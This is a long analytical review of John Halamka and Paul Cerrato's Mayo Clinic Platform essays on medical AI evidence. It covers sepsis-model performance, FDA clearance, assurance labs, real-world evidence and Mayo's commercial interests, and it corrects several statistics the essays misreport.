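# John Halamka and Paul Cerrato's Mayo Clinic Platform essays on the evidence for medical AI

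## The blog, its authors and the kinds of evidence they discuss

John Halamka and Paul Cerrato write a long-running series of short essays on digital health for Mayo Clinic Platform, a division of the American not-for-profit hospital group Mayo Clinic. Many of the essays concern artificial intelligence in medicine, such as programs that look for polyps during a colonoscopy, predict who will return to hospital, or answer a doctor's questions. They repeatedly discuss whether such programs work and what evidence would show it. The organisation they work for tests such programs, helps other companies sell them and, since November 2026, has sold one of its own.

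### The authors and their employer

Halamka is a physician. EIT Health's *John Halamka*, a short event biography, lists training in emergency medicine and medical informatics (the handling of health data), more than 25 years of work on health care information strategy, and time as chief information officer at Beth Israel in Massachusetts. He joined Mayo on 1 January 2020 to run the Platform. According to Health Data Management's *Halamka looks to scale digital health globally for Mayo Clinic*, he described the job in a blog post as leading "a portfolio of new digital platform businesses". Mayo Clinic lists his 2026 title as Dwight and Dian Diercks President of Mayo Clinic Platform.

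Cerrato holds a master's degree and signs the essays as senior research analyst and communications specialist at the Platform. The essays both review research and form part of the Platform's communications. His books with Halamka include *The Digital Reconstruction of Healthcare* (2021), which the bookseller Akademibokhandeln describes as a work for clinicians, hospital IT managers, executives and insurers.

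Halamka advocates medical AI, but cautiously. Southwick (2025), in *Mayo Clinic's John Halamka*, reported his remarks at a digital health conference that February. Halamka argued that "We have to use AI" because ageing societies will not have enough caregivers, and he expected that failing to use it would in some cases become malpractice. He also said that all generative AI produces some invented statements, and that hospitals should monitor algorithms after launch as regulators monitor drugs.

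Vaidya and Hughes (2026), in *Mayo Clinic Platform launches AI tool to streamline clinical decision-making*, call the Platform Mayo's health tech innovation arm. It works with hospitals, drug companies, device makers and startups. Its main asset is data. When Mayo Clinic announced a service called Platform_Insights, it said the Platform's network of patient records held 26 petabytes, including more than 3 billion laboratory tests and 1.6 billion clinical notes. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Our Platform* describes a series of services built on this data. A customer can test an idea on de-identified records, build a product with Mayo clinicians, install it in hospital systems and then monitor how it performs.

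### From GeekDoctor to the Digital Health Frontier

The essays started on GeekDoctor, Halamka's personal blog. Cerrato was sharing the byline by 26 January 2021, when Halamka and Cerrato (2021) warned hospitals in *Wearable Danger* that ransomware could get in through patients' glucose monitors and blood pressure cuffs. On 9 November 2021, a notice headed "We Moved!" announced that the two would continue to publish "Dispatch from the Digital Health Frontier" on the Mayo site. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Digital Health Frontier Blog* already had earlier posts by the two, going back to February 2021. The word "Blog" in its title later became "Column".

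Posts have become slightly less frequent. Ten appeared between 22 February and 26 April 2021, about one a week. In Mayo Clinic Platform's *Digital Health Frontier Column*, the ten posts from 23 March to 10 July 2026 were about twelve days apart. Judging by the index in late November 2026, about ten more followed, including pieces on AI agents, training clinicians to use AI, and Mayo's score for predicting hospital readmissions. The latest post on the blog page by the end of October was "Systematic Reviews, Meta-Analyses, and Subclinical Disease", which Mayo Clinic Platform introduced by remarking that even the best research has its limitations.

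The blog covers AI, but much of it is general medical commentary. Of the ten posts from spring and early summer 2026, five have a summary line that mentions AI, chatbots or deep learning. Others deal with humility in doctors, a classification of brain tumours, and the molecular study of disease. Mayo Clinic Platform also lists posts on kindness, nutrition, and why guidelines keep genetic tests from patients who might benefit.

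### What an essay looks like

Most essays take between four and nine minutes to read. They usually begin with something light. *Is the Future of AI in Good Hands?* begins with the computer HAL refusing to open the pod bay doors, and *Learning from AI's Failures* begins by defending a cliché about failure. Halamka and Cerrato then discuss a handful of papers, giving a figure or a quoted sentence from each. They often add a comment from a Mayo specialist, and they end with some advice for clinicians or hospital managers.

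Halamka and Cerrato don't explain how they find and choose the papers they discuss. Systematic reviewers state which databases they searched, what terms they used, and what rules they followed to include or exclude studies. A five-minute column shouldn't be held to that standard, but readers can't tell, without reading a paper themselves, whether it is typical of its field or simply the one Halamka and Cerrato came across.

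The amount of evidence varies a lot from essay to essay. *Can We Find an Ethical Approach to AI's Future?* (August 2026) contains a fair amount of research for its length. It opens with a papal letter and a comic strip about robots, then draws on an analysis of almost 700 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared, a study of bias in clinical models, a catalogue of AI failures, and a review of over 100 publications on what holds AI back in hospitals.

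Halamka and Cerrato, in *Are We Deploying AI Algorithms Without Appropriate Oversight?* (June 2026), lean much more on stories. Under a subtitle that begins "The evidence is telling us", they recount:

- a lawsuit over a man's death from an overdose after advice from ChatGPT;
- a relative of Halamka's who took a chatbot's reassurance about a breech birth and suffered a ruptured uterus;
- a Nevada nurse, Adam Hart, who refused to give intravenous fluids to a dialysis patient after an AI alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

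The one formal study in the essay is Stanford's evaluation of its own record-reading chatbot, which Halamka and Cerrato present as a good example. Hart's story supports the point that staff need the freedom to overrule an alert. It can't support their broader conclusion that even the most sophisticated models are "no match for years of clinical experience". A physician did back the nurse, but the claim that fluids could have caused a life-threatening complication is Hart's own belief, and one good refusal doesn't show how often nurses and alerts are each right.

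### The evidence terms

A retrospective study uses data that already existed when the researchers asked their question. Cerrato and Halamka (2021) describe a large one, in which an Israeli team used 2.1 billion laboratory results from the records of 2.8 million adults to work out what a "normal" result looks like for people of a given age, sex and state of health. Such studies cost little for their size, but the researchers have only what was recorded, about patients who weren't chosen with the question in mind.

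A prospective study sets its question and method first and then follows new patients. A randomised controlled trial (RCT) is a prospective study that assigns people by chance to an intervention or a comparison. In another essay from October 2021, on bowel and stomach disease, the same authors describe a trial that assigned more than 500 patients to ordinary colonoscopy and more than 500 to colonoscopy with software that points out polyps. Doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 29.1% of the software group and 20.3% of the other. Because patients were assigned by chance, the software probably caused the difference. But Nayantara Coelho-Prabhu, a Mayo gastroenterologist, points out in the essay that most of the extra growths found were small, and that it is unclear how much finding very small polyps matters to patients.

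Real-world evidence means findings from routine care data, such as health records and insurance claims, and most of it is retrospective. When Halamka looked into the breech birth for his relative, he assembled a group of matched cases and found a fivefold risk of death or serious harm to the baby. Those cases probably came from ordinary patient records, which would make his finding real-world evidence produced for a single patient.

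External validation is testing a model on patients from a place or dataset it was not built on. Southwick reports Halamka's example of a Mayo algorithm that predicts death and illness from heart disease. It works very well in people with a body mass index below 31 and less well in those above 35. A hospital with heavier patients than Mayo's would get worse results from the same software, and would not know it without testing the software on its own patients.

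The next terms describe how often a test is right. Suppose 1,000 patients take a test and 50 of them are ill. The test flags 100 people, 40 of whom are ill.

| | Ill | Not ill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 890 | 900 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom a test flags (40 of 50, or 80%). Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it does not flag (890 of 950, or about 94%). Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the condition (40 of 100, or 40%). The test therefore raises 60 false alarms and only 40 true ones, even though its sensitivity and specificity look respectable.

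Positive predictive value also depends on how common the illness is among the people tested. If only 10 people in 1,000 are ill, the same test detects 8 of them and wrongly flags about 63 of the 990 healthy people, so its positive predictive value falls to about 11%. This is one reason why a result from a specialist clinic may not carry over to general practice.

"Accuracy", a figure that appears often in the essays, is the share of all verdicts that are correct. Here it is 930 out of 1,000, or 93%, which is lower than the 95% that a useless test would score by never flagging anybody.

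Many algorithms give each patient a score, and someone must choose the cut-off above which the score triggers an alert. The area under the curve (AUC) does not depend on that choice. It is the chance that a model scores a random person with the condition above a random person without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the example there are 50 × 950 = 47,500 pairs of one ill and one healthy person, and if no scores tie, an AUC of 0.9 means that the model ranks the ill person higher in 42,750 of them. The AUC is useful for comparing models, but it does not show how many false alarms a hospital's nurses will face at the cut-off the hospital picks.

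A test can also do well on all these measures without helping patients, if doctors ignore it or have no good treatment for what it finds. To find out whether patients do better, researchers have to compare those treated with the tool and those treated without it, which is why randomised trials matter so much in arguments about medical AI.

The essays on chatbots use three more terms. A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and produces text in reply to a prompt. A hallucination is a statement by an LLM that is not supported by its source or the facts. Triage is deciding how urgently a patient needs care, which some people now use LLMs to do.

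### What Mayo stands to gain, and where the authors disclose it

Mayo has a commercial stake in several of the things the essays discuss, most basically the checking of algorithms. HIT Consultant, a trade news site, described the Platform's services for developers in March 2024. Platform_Validate assesses how an algorithm performs, and Platform_Deploy helps install it in hospitals. A "qualification" process adds a clinical review and a risk assessment. Developers can also get standard contracts, marketing opportunities and access to the hospitals in Mayo's care network. The Platform therefore examines products and helps to sell them, and the examination has a market value of its own. In August 2026 the company Ubie publicised that its software for patient call centres had become a "qualified solution" (Pennic, 2026, *Ubie Announces Smart Support as a Qualified Solution on Mayo Clinic Platform*).

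The Platform also runs Accelerate, a programme for young companies. Pennic (2026), in *Mayo Clinic Platform Accelerate Launches Multiyear Pathway for 12 Clinical AI Startups*, reported the programme's move to multiyear terms that September. OpenEvidence, a company from the programme, makes a medical search tool that runs on a language model. Halamka and Cerrato, in *Comparing Large Language Models in Healthcare* (February 2025), name it as one of two products that draw on "far more reliable biomedical data sets" than most language models do. In a footnote marked with an asterisk, they state that Mayo has a financial interest in the company and will spend any revenue on its not-for-profit mission, but they do not give the size or form of the interest. The disclosure is clear and well placed, and it is needed because the essay gives test results for many of the other models it names but none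 for OpenEvidence (a later section covers the tool's test results).

Halamka has also chaired the board of the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), which promotes good practice in testing and deploying medical AI. CHAI named him chair in March 2024, and he still held the post in February 2025, when it quoted him as chairman. Whether he held it in late 2026 is uncertain. In April 2025 he and Cerrato wrote about CHAI's framework as a way to make AI models safer and more effective. When the Platform launched Solutions Studio, a service that brings AI products to hospitals, Sonya Makhni said in a Mayo Clinic release that CHAI's guiding principles were the service's foundation. Makhni is the Platform's medical director of solutions and has co-written at least one of the essays.

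The newest and most direct interest is the Platform's own AI decision-support product, which it put on the market on 3 November 2026. Pennic (2026), in *Mayo Clinic Platform Unveils EHR-Integrated Clinical Decision Support Engine Across 35+ Subspecialties*, describes a chat tool, built on a language model, that works inside the electronic health record, answers clinicians' questions in more than 35 specialties and cites the literature. It includes 22 risk and diagnostic calculators, some of them Mayo's own. It is available to Mayo's clinicians and to outside hospitals in the Platform's provider programmes. Any other language models for doctors that Halamka and Cerrato compare in future will be competitors to their employer's product.

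Every essay names the authors' employer in the byline, but disclosure is otherwise uneven. The OpenEvidence footnote concerns a stake in a named company. Neither the June nor the August 2026 essay has a similar note, though both reach conclusions that bear on the Platform's business. The June essay closes by praising Mayo's own review process, which had covered over 100 clinical AI applications that year, and refers to its "early success" without giving any results for patients. In August the authors complain that the country has no recognised baseline for validating AI and that hospitals must each invent their own. They may well be right, but the Platform sells validation, and readers can't learn that from the byline alone.

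## The call for prospective trials of medical algorithms, 2021 to 2026

In *How is AI Impacting Health Care Today?*, published on 22 January 2021, Halamka and Cerrato wrote that any claim about diagnosis or treatment made for a medical algorithm needs prospective studies "at the very least", and that too many developers were still relying on retrospective analysis. The appendix to their own review for the journal NEJM Catalyst listed only 5 RCTs and 9 other prospective studies, while vendors were offering thousands of AI products and services.

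Halamka and Cerrato named three tools with good evidence: one estimates the risk of colorectal cancer, another helps manage type 1 diabetes, and the third screens for diabetic eye disease. But they also warned that the FDA had cleared some algorithms based on data from very few patients.

The essay gives no reason for preferring prospective studies. The usual reason is that testing a model on new patients tends to expose two problems with developing it from old records. The developer can keep adjusting the model until it fits those records, and the records may contain clues, such as a doctor's order for a blood test, that come too late to help in caring for a patient.

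### The dementia example

Halamka and Cerrato illustrated how weak the evidence could be with a large US company's press release about a system that might diagnose dementia from a person's voice. The system had an AUC of 0.74, which they took to mean that it would miss at least one in four patients with dementia.

That is a mistake. The AUC measures how well a system ranks people, while the number of patients it overlooks depends on the cut-off. As an illustration, suppose that the scores of each group follow a bell curve and that the two curves are equally wide. An AUC of 0.74 then allows all of these results, among many others:

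| Dementia patients flagged | Dementia patients missed | Healthy people wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 64% |
| 75% | 25% | 41% |
| 50% | 50% | 18% |

The authors couldn't infer a miss rate of one in four from the AUC, because the same AUC is also compatible with a miss rate of one in ten or one in two. They were still right to be unimpressed, since a system that must wrongly flag almost two thirds of healthy people to find nine in ten patients isn't much use for screening. *Transforming sepsis management*, a review of AI for sepsis, makes the general point that hospitals also need to know sensitivity and positive predictive value at the threshold they will use.

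### The Epic Sepsis Model

Halamka and Cerrato's most detailed case of a failed algorithm is the Epic Sepsis Model, which they discuss in *Learning from AI's Failures*. The model comes with the electronic health record software that Epic sells to a large share of American hospitals. Every 15 minutes it calculates a patient's risk of sepsis from the record. In 2021 Andrew Wong and other researchers at the University of Michigan reported that the model had an AUC of 0.63 when tested on 38,455 adult hospital stays at their own medical centre.

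Halamka and Cerrato quote the main counts: sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, and the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases. By subtraction, the model flagged 843 sepsis cases and raised alerts in 6,128 stays without sepsis.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

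The model caught 843 of 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. Its positive predictive value was about 12% (843 of 6,971 flagged), so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

The essay also mentions 183 patients, 7% of the sepsis cases, without explaining the figure. These are the patients the model flagged who had not received timely antibiotics, so they are the ones an alert could most plausibly have helped. They account for about one in 38 of the stays with an alert.

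Epic had reported a much better AUC, between 0.76 and 0.83. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, researcher Karandeep Singh explained the gap. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model had therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognised. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of federal agencies and excluded scores from after a clinician had acted. Singh said Epic's definition was unhelpful to hospitals and patients, but he did not call its analysis wrong.

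Halamka and Cerrato don't give Epic's reply, which Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to flag more patients, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals should do first. It added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. That figure came from the researchers, but Epic presented it more favorably.

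The complaint about the threshold doesn't account for the model's poor performance. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, Michigan's hospital had itself adopted that threshold, which was within the range Epic suggested. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, but the model would have missed even more sepsis cases than the two thirds it already missed. The AUC of 0.63 doesn't depend on the threshold. Epic had a stronger response on secrecy. Halamka and Cerrato wrote that little information was available about how the software worked, whereas Epic said that its customers' administrators could see the full formula.

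The essay doesn't remark on the irony that the Michigan study was itself retrospective. Old records were enough to show that the model did badly. This doesn't undermine the demand for prospective studies, because a model that can't pick out last year's sepsis patients is unlikely to pick out next year's, but one that does well on last year's may have been relying on treatment or tests the doctors had already ordered. A later Michigan study suggests that Epic's model was doing that. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* reports that the model did no better than chance on data from before patients had received any treatment or tests. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (June 2026) reports that AUCs in outside tests varied widely, from 0.47 to 0.83.

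Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems that had each tuned it first. It beat the old version at every site, with AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. To compare the sites, the researchers set each site's cut-off score so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. These cut-offs ranged from 14 to 37. Between 13% and 26% of the flagged visits were sepsis cases (the positive predictive value), and the rest were false alarms.

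This also tests the authors' reading of AUC. If the reasoning in the dementia example were correct, the four sites would have missed between 8% and 18% of sepsis cases. All four missed 40%, because the researchers chose a cut-off that produced that rate.

The new study meets the standard of January 2021 because it is prospective, but Wong and colleagues did not design it to answer the main question, whether fewer patients died. They also warn that alerts may have prompted some of the antibiotic orders and cultures they used to identify sepsis, which would make the model look more accurate than it is. At Michigan, the analysis excluded 30% of sepsis cases because the patients became septic in the first hour without a blood count, when Epic advises against relying on the score. As of August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version.

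### Referees, model cards and assurance laboratories

In January 2021 Halamka and Cerrato wanted an impartial reviewer, similar to the magazine Consumer Reports, to evaluate medical AI products and summarise the evidence for each. They returned to the idea after the Epic study, describing an impartial system that would review each product and issue a model card, a short standard summary of a model's strengths and weaknesses. They worried that bad results were making clinicians cynical about all AI, including tools with good evidence.

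*Responsible AI Requires a Delicate Balancing Act* describes a rule from the federal office for health information technology that requires software vendors to disclose how their algorithms are fair, valid and safe. The office does not test or approve the algorithms itself, so buyers must judge them from the vendors' disclosures.

Many hospitals do little to evaluate the AI models they buy. In *AI for Sale*, Cerrato and Halamka cite a survey of more than 2,400 hospitals and say that 56% of those using AI models had evaluated them for bias, but 56% is the share that had not. Tradeoffs, a health policy podcast that interviewed the survey's lead researcher, Paige Nong, gives the share that had as 44%. The error weakens Cerrato and Halamka's case that hospitals should check more. Only 61% had tested their models for accuracy. Nong also found that well-resourced hospitals were more likely to evaluate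 their models, which is a good argument for a shared service.

The plan for such a service came in January 2024. Halamka and Cerrato, in *Is Your AI Algorithm Ready for Prime Time?*, described a national network of "assurance labs" that hospitals, technology companies and federal agencies were working to establish, with CHAI, the coalition whose board Halamka chaired, in a leading role. The laboratories would have five tasks:

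- evaluate a model's technical performance and potential for bias;
- assess how it performs in subgroups of patients;
- evaluate its usability in prospective studies;
- simulate, before launch, what would happen if a hospital acted on its output, given the hospital's policies and the number of staff available;
- monitor it after launch.

The list is sensible, and the simulation would have been particularly useful for the sepsis model, whose false alarms took up so much staff time. But none of the tasks requires a trial of whether patients do better. Only one calls for prospective studies, and those concern usability.

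Halamka and Cerrato considered who should run the laboratories. Small hospitals would struggle to afford their own. They wrote that having large AI developers run them would be "not an ideal situation for ethical reasons". They didn't mention that the same objection applies, at least in part, to academic medical centres that develop and sell algorithms, including Mayo.

CHAI was to refine the plan, along with a national registry of how models perform, over the "next 1-2 quarters". More than two and a half years later, in August 2026, Halamka and Cerrato described an "absence of any nationally recognized baseline validation" and said hospitals were building their own frameworks. They did not mention the laboratories. Some may have opened, but they had evidently not become the national check the authors had hoped for.

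In *How Do You Construct a Safe, Effective Algorithm?*, Halamka, Cerrato and Makhni compare CHAI's model cards to food labels and say that the cards list a model's type, main performance figures and security credentials. A card makes products easier to compare, but it can't improve the evidence. If a developer has only retrospective results, the card will show those.

### Does the Validate tool meet the standard?

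The Platform has its own service for checking algorithms, Validate, which Halamka and colleagues describe in the same essay. A developer submits an algorithm, and Validate runs it on data from more than 10 million patients, including some from urban and rural communities in Minnesota, Florida and Arizona. The developer receives a report of the algorithm's sensitivity, specificity, predictive values and AUC. A separate bias report covers features such as age and ethnicity.

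This is external validation on an unusually large scale for a company that built its model elsewhere. The same kind of test revealed the Epic model's flaws, and hospitals would be better off if every vendor had to pass one. Testing a model that Mayo built from the same pool of records would count as external validation only if the test patients came from a different place or dataset.

In both cases, Validate applies a model to existing records rather than testing it in a prospective study. Halamka and Cerrato said in 2021 that this type of evidence was not enough to support a diagnostic or therapeutic claim. The essay's term for the service, "statistical validation", is fair, but the process it describes omits a prospective study. The developer goes from external validation to the question of FDA clearance, then to installation in the hospital, and finally to monitoring. Monitoring does follow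 new patients, but only after the hospital has started using the tool on them.

### FDA clearance and the August 2026 essay

By August 2026, Halamka and Cerrato were arguing for regulation. They say that companies that profit from AI can't be its main regulators, and that the FDA's process is too weak to compensate. In their view, the patchwork of hospital frameworks lets some risks through and also harms patients by delaying useful tools.

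Their main evidence about the FDA comes from *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a study of the public summaries of 691 AI devices that the agency had cleared by July 2023. Of these, 668 went through the 510(k) process, in which the manufacturer has to show that a new device is substantially equivalent to a "predicate" already legally on the market, but does not always have to supply independent clinical evidence. The predicate may have been cleared the same way, so a chain of devices can build up in which each is similar enough to the last but none has been rigorously tested on patients.

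The essay correctly reports that only six devices had data from randomised trials and only three reported patient outcomes. But it misstates the safety finding when it says that just 28.2% of the devices "had undergone" a premarket safety assessment. Lin and colleagues found that 28.2% of the summaries *reported* one, and some of the other manufacturers may have done an assessment that the summary left out. The same caution applies to the figure for randomised trials, because 323 summaries did not state a study design.

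The data are also older than they may seem. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (August 2026) gives a total almost twice as large as Lin and colleagues' but the same number tested on outcomes. Manufacturers of devices cleared from 2021 onwards were more likely to have checked for demographic bias but less likely to have reported a safety assessment (13.4%, against 36.8% for earlier devices).

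Two other statistics in the essay need more correction. Halamka and Cerrato say that 74.7% of clinical machine learning models had some form of sociodemographic bias, citing a review by Michael Colacci and colleagues. *Unequal outcomes*, an account of the review from the Schwartz Reisman Institute at Colacci's university, explains that the team looked at 91 studies that had evaluated models for bias, and that nearly three quarters of them, which would be 68, found it. Researchers are probably more likely to look for bias where they suspect it and to publish when they find it, so the figure is weak evidence of how common bias is in clinical models generally.

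The essay then says that Kerstin Denecke and colleagues found more than 1,900 incidents since 2008, over 100 of them in health care, in a public repository of AI failures. *The Unexpected Harms of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (Denecke, Lopez-Campos and colleagues, 2025) analysed four incidents selected from the repository, so the totals can only describe the repository as a whole. A companion paper, *The Unintended Harm of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Denecke, Lopez-Campos and May, 2025), counted 82 health-related incidents there. A different date or definition could explain the lower count. A list of reported incidents gives no rate of harm, since nobody knows how many times people used the tools without incident. The essay also doesn't mention that the algorithm that delayed kidney transplants did so for Black patients, which would have supported its argument about bias.

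None of these errors overturns the argument about the FDA, which rests mainly on how 510(k) works. But the essay is vague about what should replace 510(k). Halamka and Cerrato want a "more coherent and trustworthy" approach to regulation, without saying whether it should require the prospective studies they asked for in 2021.

### Which tools need a randomised trial?

Six randomised trials for 691 devices seems very few, and Cerrato and Halamka make a similar point in *AI for Sale*, citing another FDA analysis in which only 2% of the clinically tested devices had been in an RCT. It is less clear that every device needed one. About 77% of the devices that Lin and colleagues studied were for radiology, and many such tools measure something or clean up an image. One example is THINQ, a program for brain scans. Its manufacturer compared its results with images that experts had labelled and checked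 that repeat scans gave the same answer, which seems about the right test for a measuring tool. A randomised trial would mostly test whether patients benefit when doctors know the measurement, rather than how well the software works.

This argument holds only if the experts' images resemble those of the patients the hospital will scan, and the median study in the FDA summaries had only 300 participants. It also doesn't cover software that tells staff whom to treat, because such software can be accurate and still do harm, depending on how people respond.

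In their June 2026 essay, Halamka and Cerrato tell the story of Adam Hart, a Nevada nurse who refused to give fluids to a dialysis patient after an AI sepsis alert. Hart explained that the patient's kidneys couldn't cope and that the fluid might end up in her lungs, but the charge nurse told him to go ahead because of the alert. A physician overheard the argument and ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid. The essay doesn't identify the system or give its error rate. If it was like Epic's, most of its alerts were false, and a ward that treats every alert as an order will give many patients treatment they don't need. A trial comparing wards with and without the alert might detect this overtreatment, which a study of the model's accuracy would miss.

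The same essay presents Mayo's internal review as the better way. Mayo reviews every clinical AI application for performance, safety, training, workflow and privacy, among other things, before staff may use it. It bars complex tools from influencing urgent or critical decisions unless a qualified clinician reviews the case and makes the decision. That rule is reasonable, but Hart's hospital also had qualified people involved, and one of them agreed with the machine. Halamka and Cerrato don't say how many of the 100-odd applications Mayo turned down that year, or whether it asks for prospective evidence.

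### How many trials there are now

There are certainly more RCTs than the five the authors listed in 2020. The newest general count is in *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (October 2026), a systematic review that includes 54 RCTs from 17 countries, the earliest from 2017. The true total is almost certainly higher, because the review had narrow criteria and its search ended in April 2025. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* (August 2026), whose search extended a year further, found 31 RCTs in heart and circulatory disease alone, with almost 1.7 million patients in total.

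More trials are on the way. *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identified 8,532 AI-related studies on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US register, though not all of them are randomised. There are fewer trials of tools that advise doctors on hospital patients. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (August 2026) screened 438 records and found nine eligible studies, six of them randomised trials.

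## Real-world evidence and the limits of randomised trials, 2021 to 2026

Three months after demanding prospective studies of algorithms, Halamka and Cerrato (2021) argued in *It's OK to Break the Rules Now and Then* that medicine relies too heavily on randomised controlled trials (RCTs). They wrote that fear of backing a treatment that no RCT supports creates an inertia that hurts patients. RCTs are expensive and often take years, and some are too small to detect a real benefit. Analysing large sets of patient records is much quicker, and Halamka and Cerrato thought it could supplement RCTs and "in some cases be substituted for" them.

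Halamka and Cerrato didn't want to abandon RCTs, which they credited with ending the routine use of radical mastectomy and the liberal prescribing of hormone replacement therapy. The hormone example is awkward for their case, because large observational studies had suggested that the hormones protected women's hearts until an RCT found that they raised the risk of heart disease. The likely explanation is confounding, since women who took hormones tended to be healthier to begin with. Researchers can adjust only for differences that appear in the records.

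### Rofecoxib

The essay's best example is the painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx. In *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death* (2005), David Graham and colleagues studied about 1.4 million Californians in the Kaiser Permanente health system who had taken anti-inflammatory painkillers. They matched each of the 8,143 people who had a heart attack or sudden cardiac death with four others of the same age, sex and region, and compared the drugs the two groups had been taking.

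Halamka and Cerrato report that the odds of serious heart disease were 59% greater on rofecoxib than "among controls", and 258% greater at high doses. The percentages are right, but the comparison group is wrong. Graham and colleagues compared rofecoxib with celecoxib, a rival drug of the same class. They also compared it with "remote use", meaning a patient's last supply of such painkillers had run out more than 60 days earlier. In the table, an odds ratio of 1 means no difference, and the brackets give the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data.

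| Rofecoxib dose | Odds ratio against celecoxib | Odds ratio against remote use |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 1.59 (1.10–2.32) | 1.34 (0.98–1.82) |
| 25 mg a day or less | 1.47 (0.99–2.17) | 1.23 (0.89–1.71) |
| More than 25 mg a day | 3.58 (1.27–10.11) | 3.00 (1.09–8.31) |

Compared with remote use, the overall increase is smaller and could be due to chance. Only 68 of the 8,143 patients had been taking rofecoxib, ten of them at the high dose, so there were few cases to analyse even in 2.3 million person-years of records.

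The first evidence of the risk had also come from randomised trials. *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* recounts that in 2000 the VIGOR trial showed more heart attacks on rofecoxib than on naproxen, another painkiller, but the difference was put down to naproxen protecting the heart. In a later trial, 45 patients on rofecoxib had cardiovascular events, against 25 on placebo, and the manufacturer withdrew the drug in September 2004. Graham and colleagues published in January 2005, and their main contribution was to check whether naproxen protected the heart. They found no protective effect (odds ratio 1.14, 1.00–1.30). Their study is a good example of records supplementing trials, but it doesn't show that records could have replaced them.

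### The vaccine study

The vaccine example is much weaker. In early 2021 doctors reported cerebral venous sinus thrombosis, a rare clot in the veins that drain the brain, in people who had recently had a Covid-19 vaccine. According to the US public health agency CDC, some American cases followed the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, and those patients also had low counts of platelets, the blood cells that help clots form.

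In *Cerebral venous sinus thrombosis (CVST) is not significantly linked to COVID-19 vaccines*, Pawlowski, Rincón-Hekking and colleagues (2021) compared how often Mayo patients had CVST in the 30 days before and the 30 days after vaccination. Halamka and Cerrato accurately report that the study found no significant association with any of the vaccines. But the records covered only 1,745 doses of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, and none of those patients had CVST.

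Finding no cases among 1,745 doses does not rule out a large risk. If the true risk per dose is *p*, the chance of seeing no cases is (1 − *p*)^1,745, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/1,745, or 1 in 580, the upper 95% limit. The official US reporting rate at the time was 0.87 cases per million people vaccinated, about 2,000 times lower than that limit. At that rate, researchers would need to repeat the study about 660 times to expect one case. Even if doctors had reported only one case in a hundred, a study of this size would very probably have found no cases.

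The Pfizer result was also imprecise. Three cases occurred in the month after vaccination and three in the month before, giving a relative risk of 1.0 with an interval from 0.23 to 4.40, so the data could not exclude a fourfold increase in risk.

Pawlowski and colleagues knew about the problem and wrote that they were unlikely to detect a signal for the Johnson & Johnson vaccine in this group. Halamka and Cerrato left out that warning and didn't mention that Halamka was a co-author of the preprint. They did disclose that nference, the data company that led the study, was a Mayo partner. Pawlowski and colleagues added in the preprint that nference worked with Janssen, the Johnson & Johnson company behind the vaccine, on unrelated projects.

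### From supplement to product

By 2023, Halamka and Cerrato were connecting their argument to a specific service. *Broadening the Approach to Evidence-Based Medicine* describes the Platform's partnership with Atropos Health, a company that uses patient records to answer doctors' questions. A doctor submits a question online, Atropos assembles a group of suitable patients from de-identified data, and the doctor gets a report.

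Their worked example is an analysis of whether clopidogrel, which prevents clots, helps patients aged 55 to 70 with raised troponin, a sign of heart muscle damage. Atropos compared 798 patients who received the drug with 4,433 who did not, and found no difference in survival after matching them on the characteristics in their records. The essay gives no confidence interval, so a reader can't tell whether the analysis ruled out a worthwhile benefit or was too imprecise to find one. Troponin can also rise without a blocked artery, for example in kidney disease. Doctors probably gave clopidogrel mostly to the patients they believed had a blockage, and matching can only partly correct for that.

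Cerrato and Halamka published their fullest critique of RCTs, *Reexamining the Evidence Behind Evidence-Based Medicine, Part 1*, in March 2025. They complain that many trials are badly designed or never finish, and that entry rules often exclude ordinary patients. They say that trials in asthma, chronic lung disease and allergic rhinitis have included only 5–10% of the patients seen in routine care. They also object that trials show what happens to the average patient, when many patients are far from average.

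Their remedy is the pragmatic trial, which has looser entry rules and collects its results from routine records. Their excellent example is a trial by W. Jones and colleagues, who used health records to find 15,076 patients with cardiovascular disease, randomly assigned them to 81 mg or 325 mg of aspirin a day, and found no difference in deaths or in hospital admissions for heart attack or stroke. The pragmatic design addresses much of the complaint about cost and narrow entry rules while keeping randomisation.

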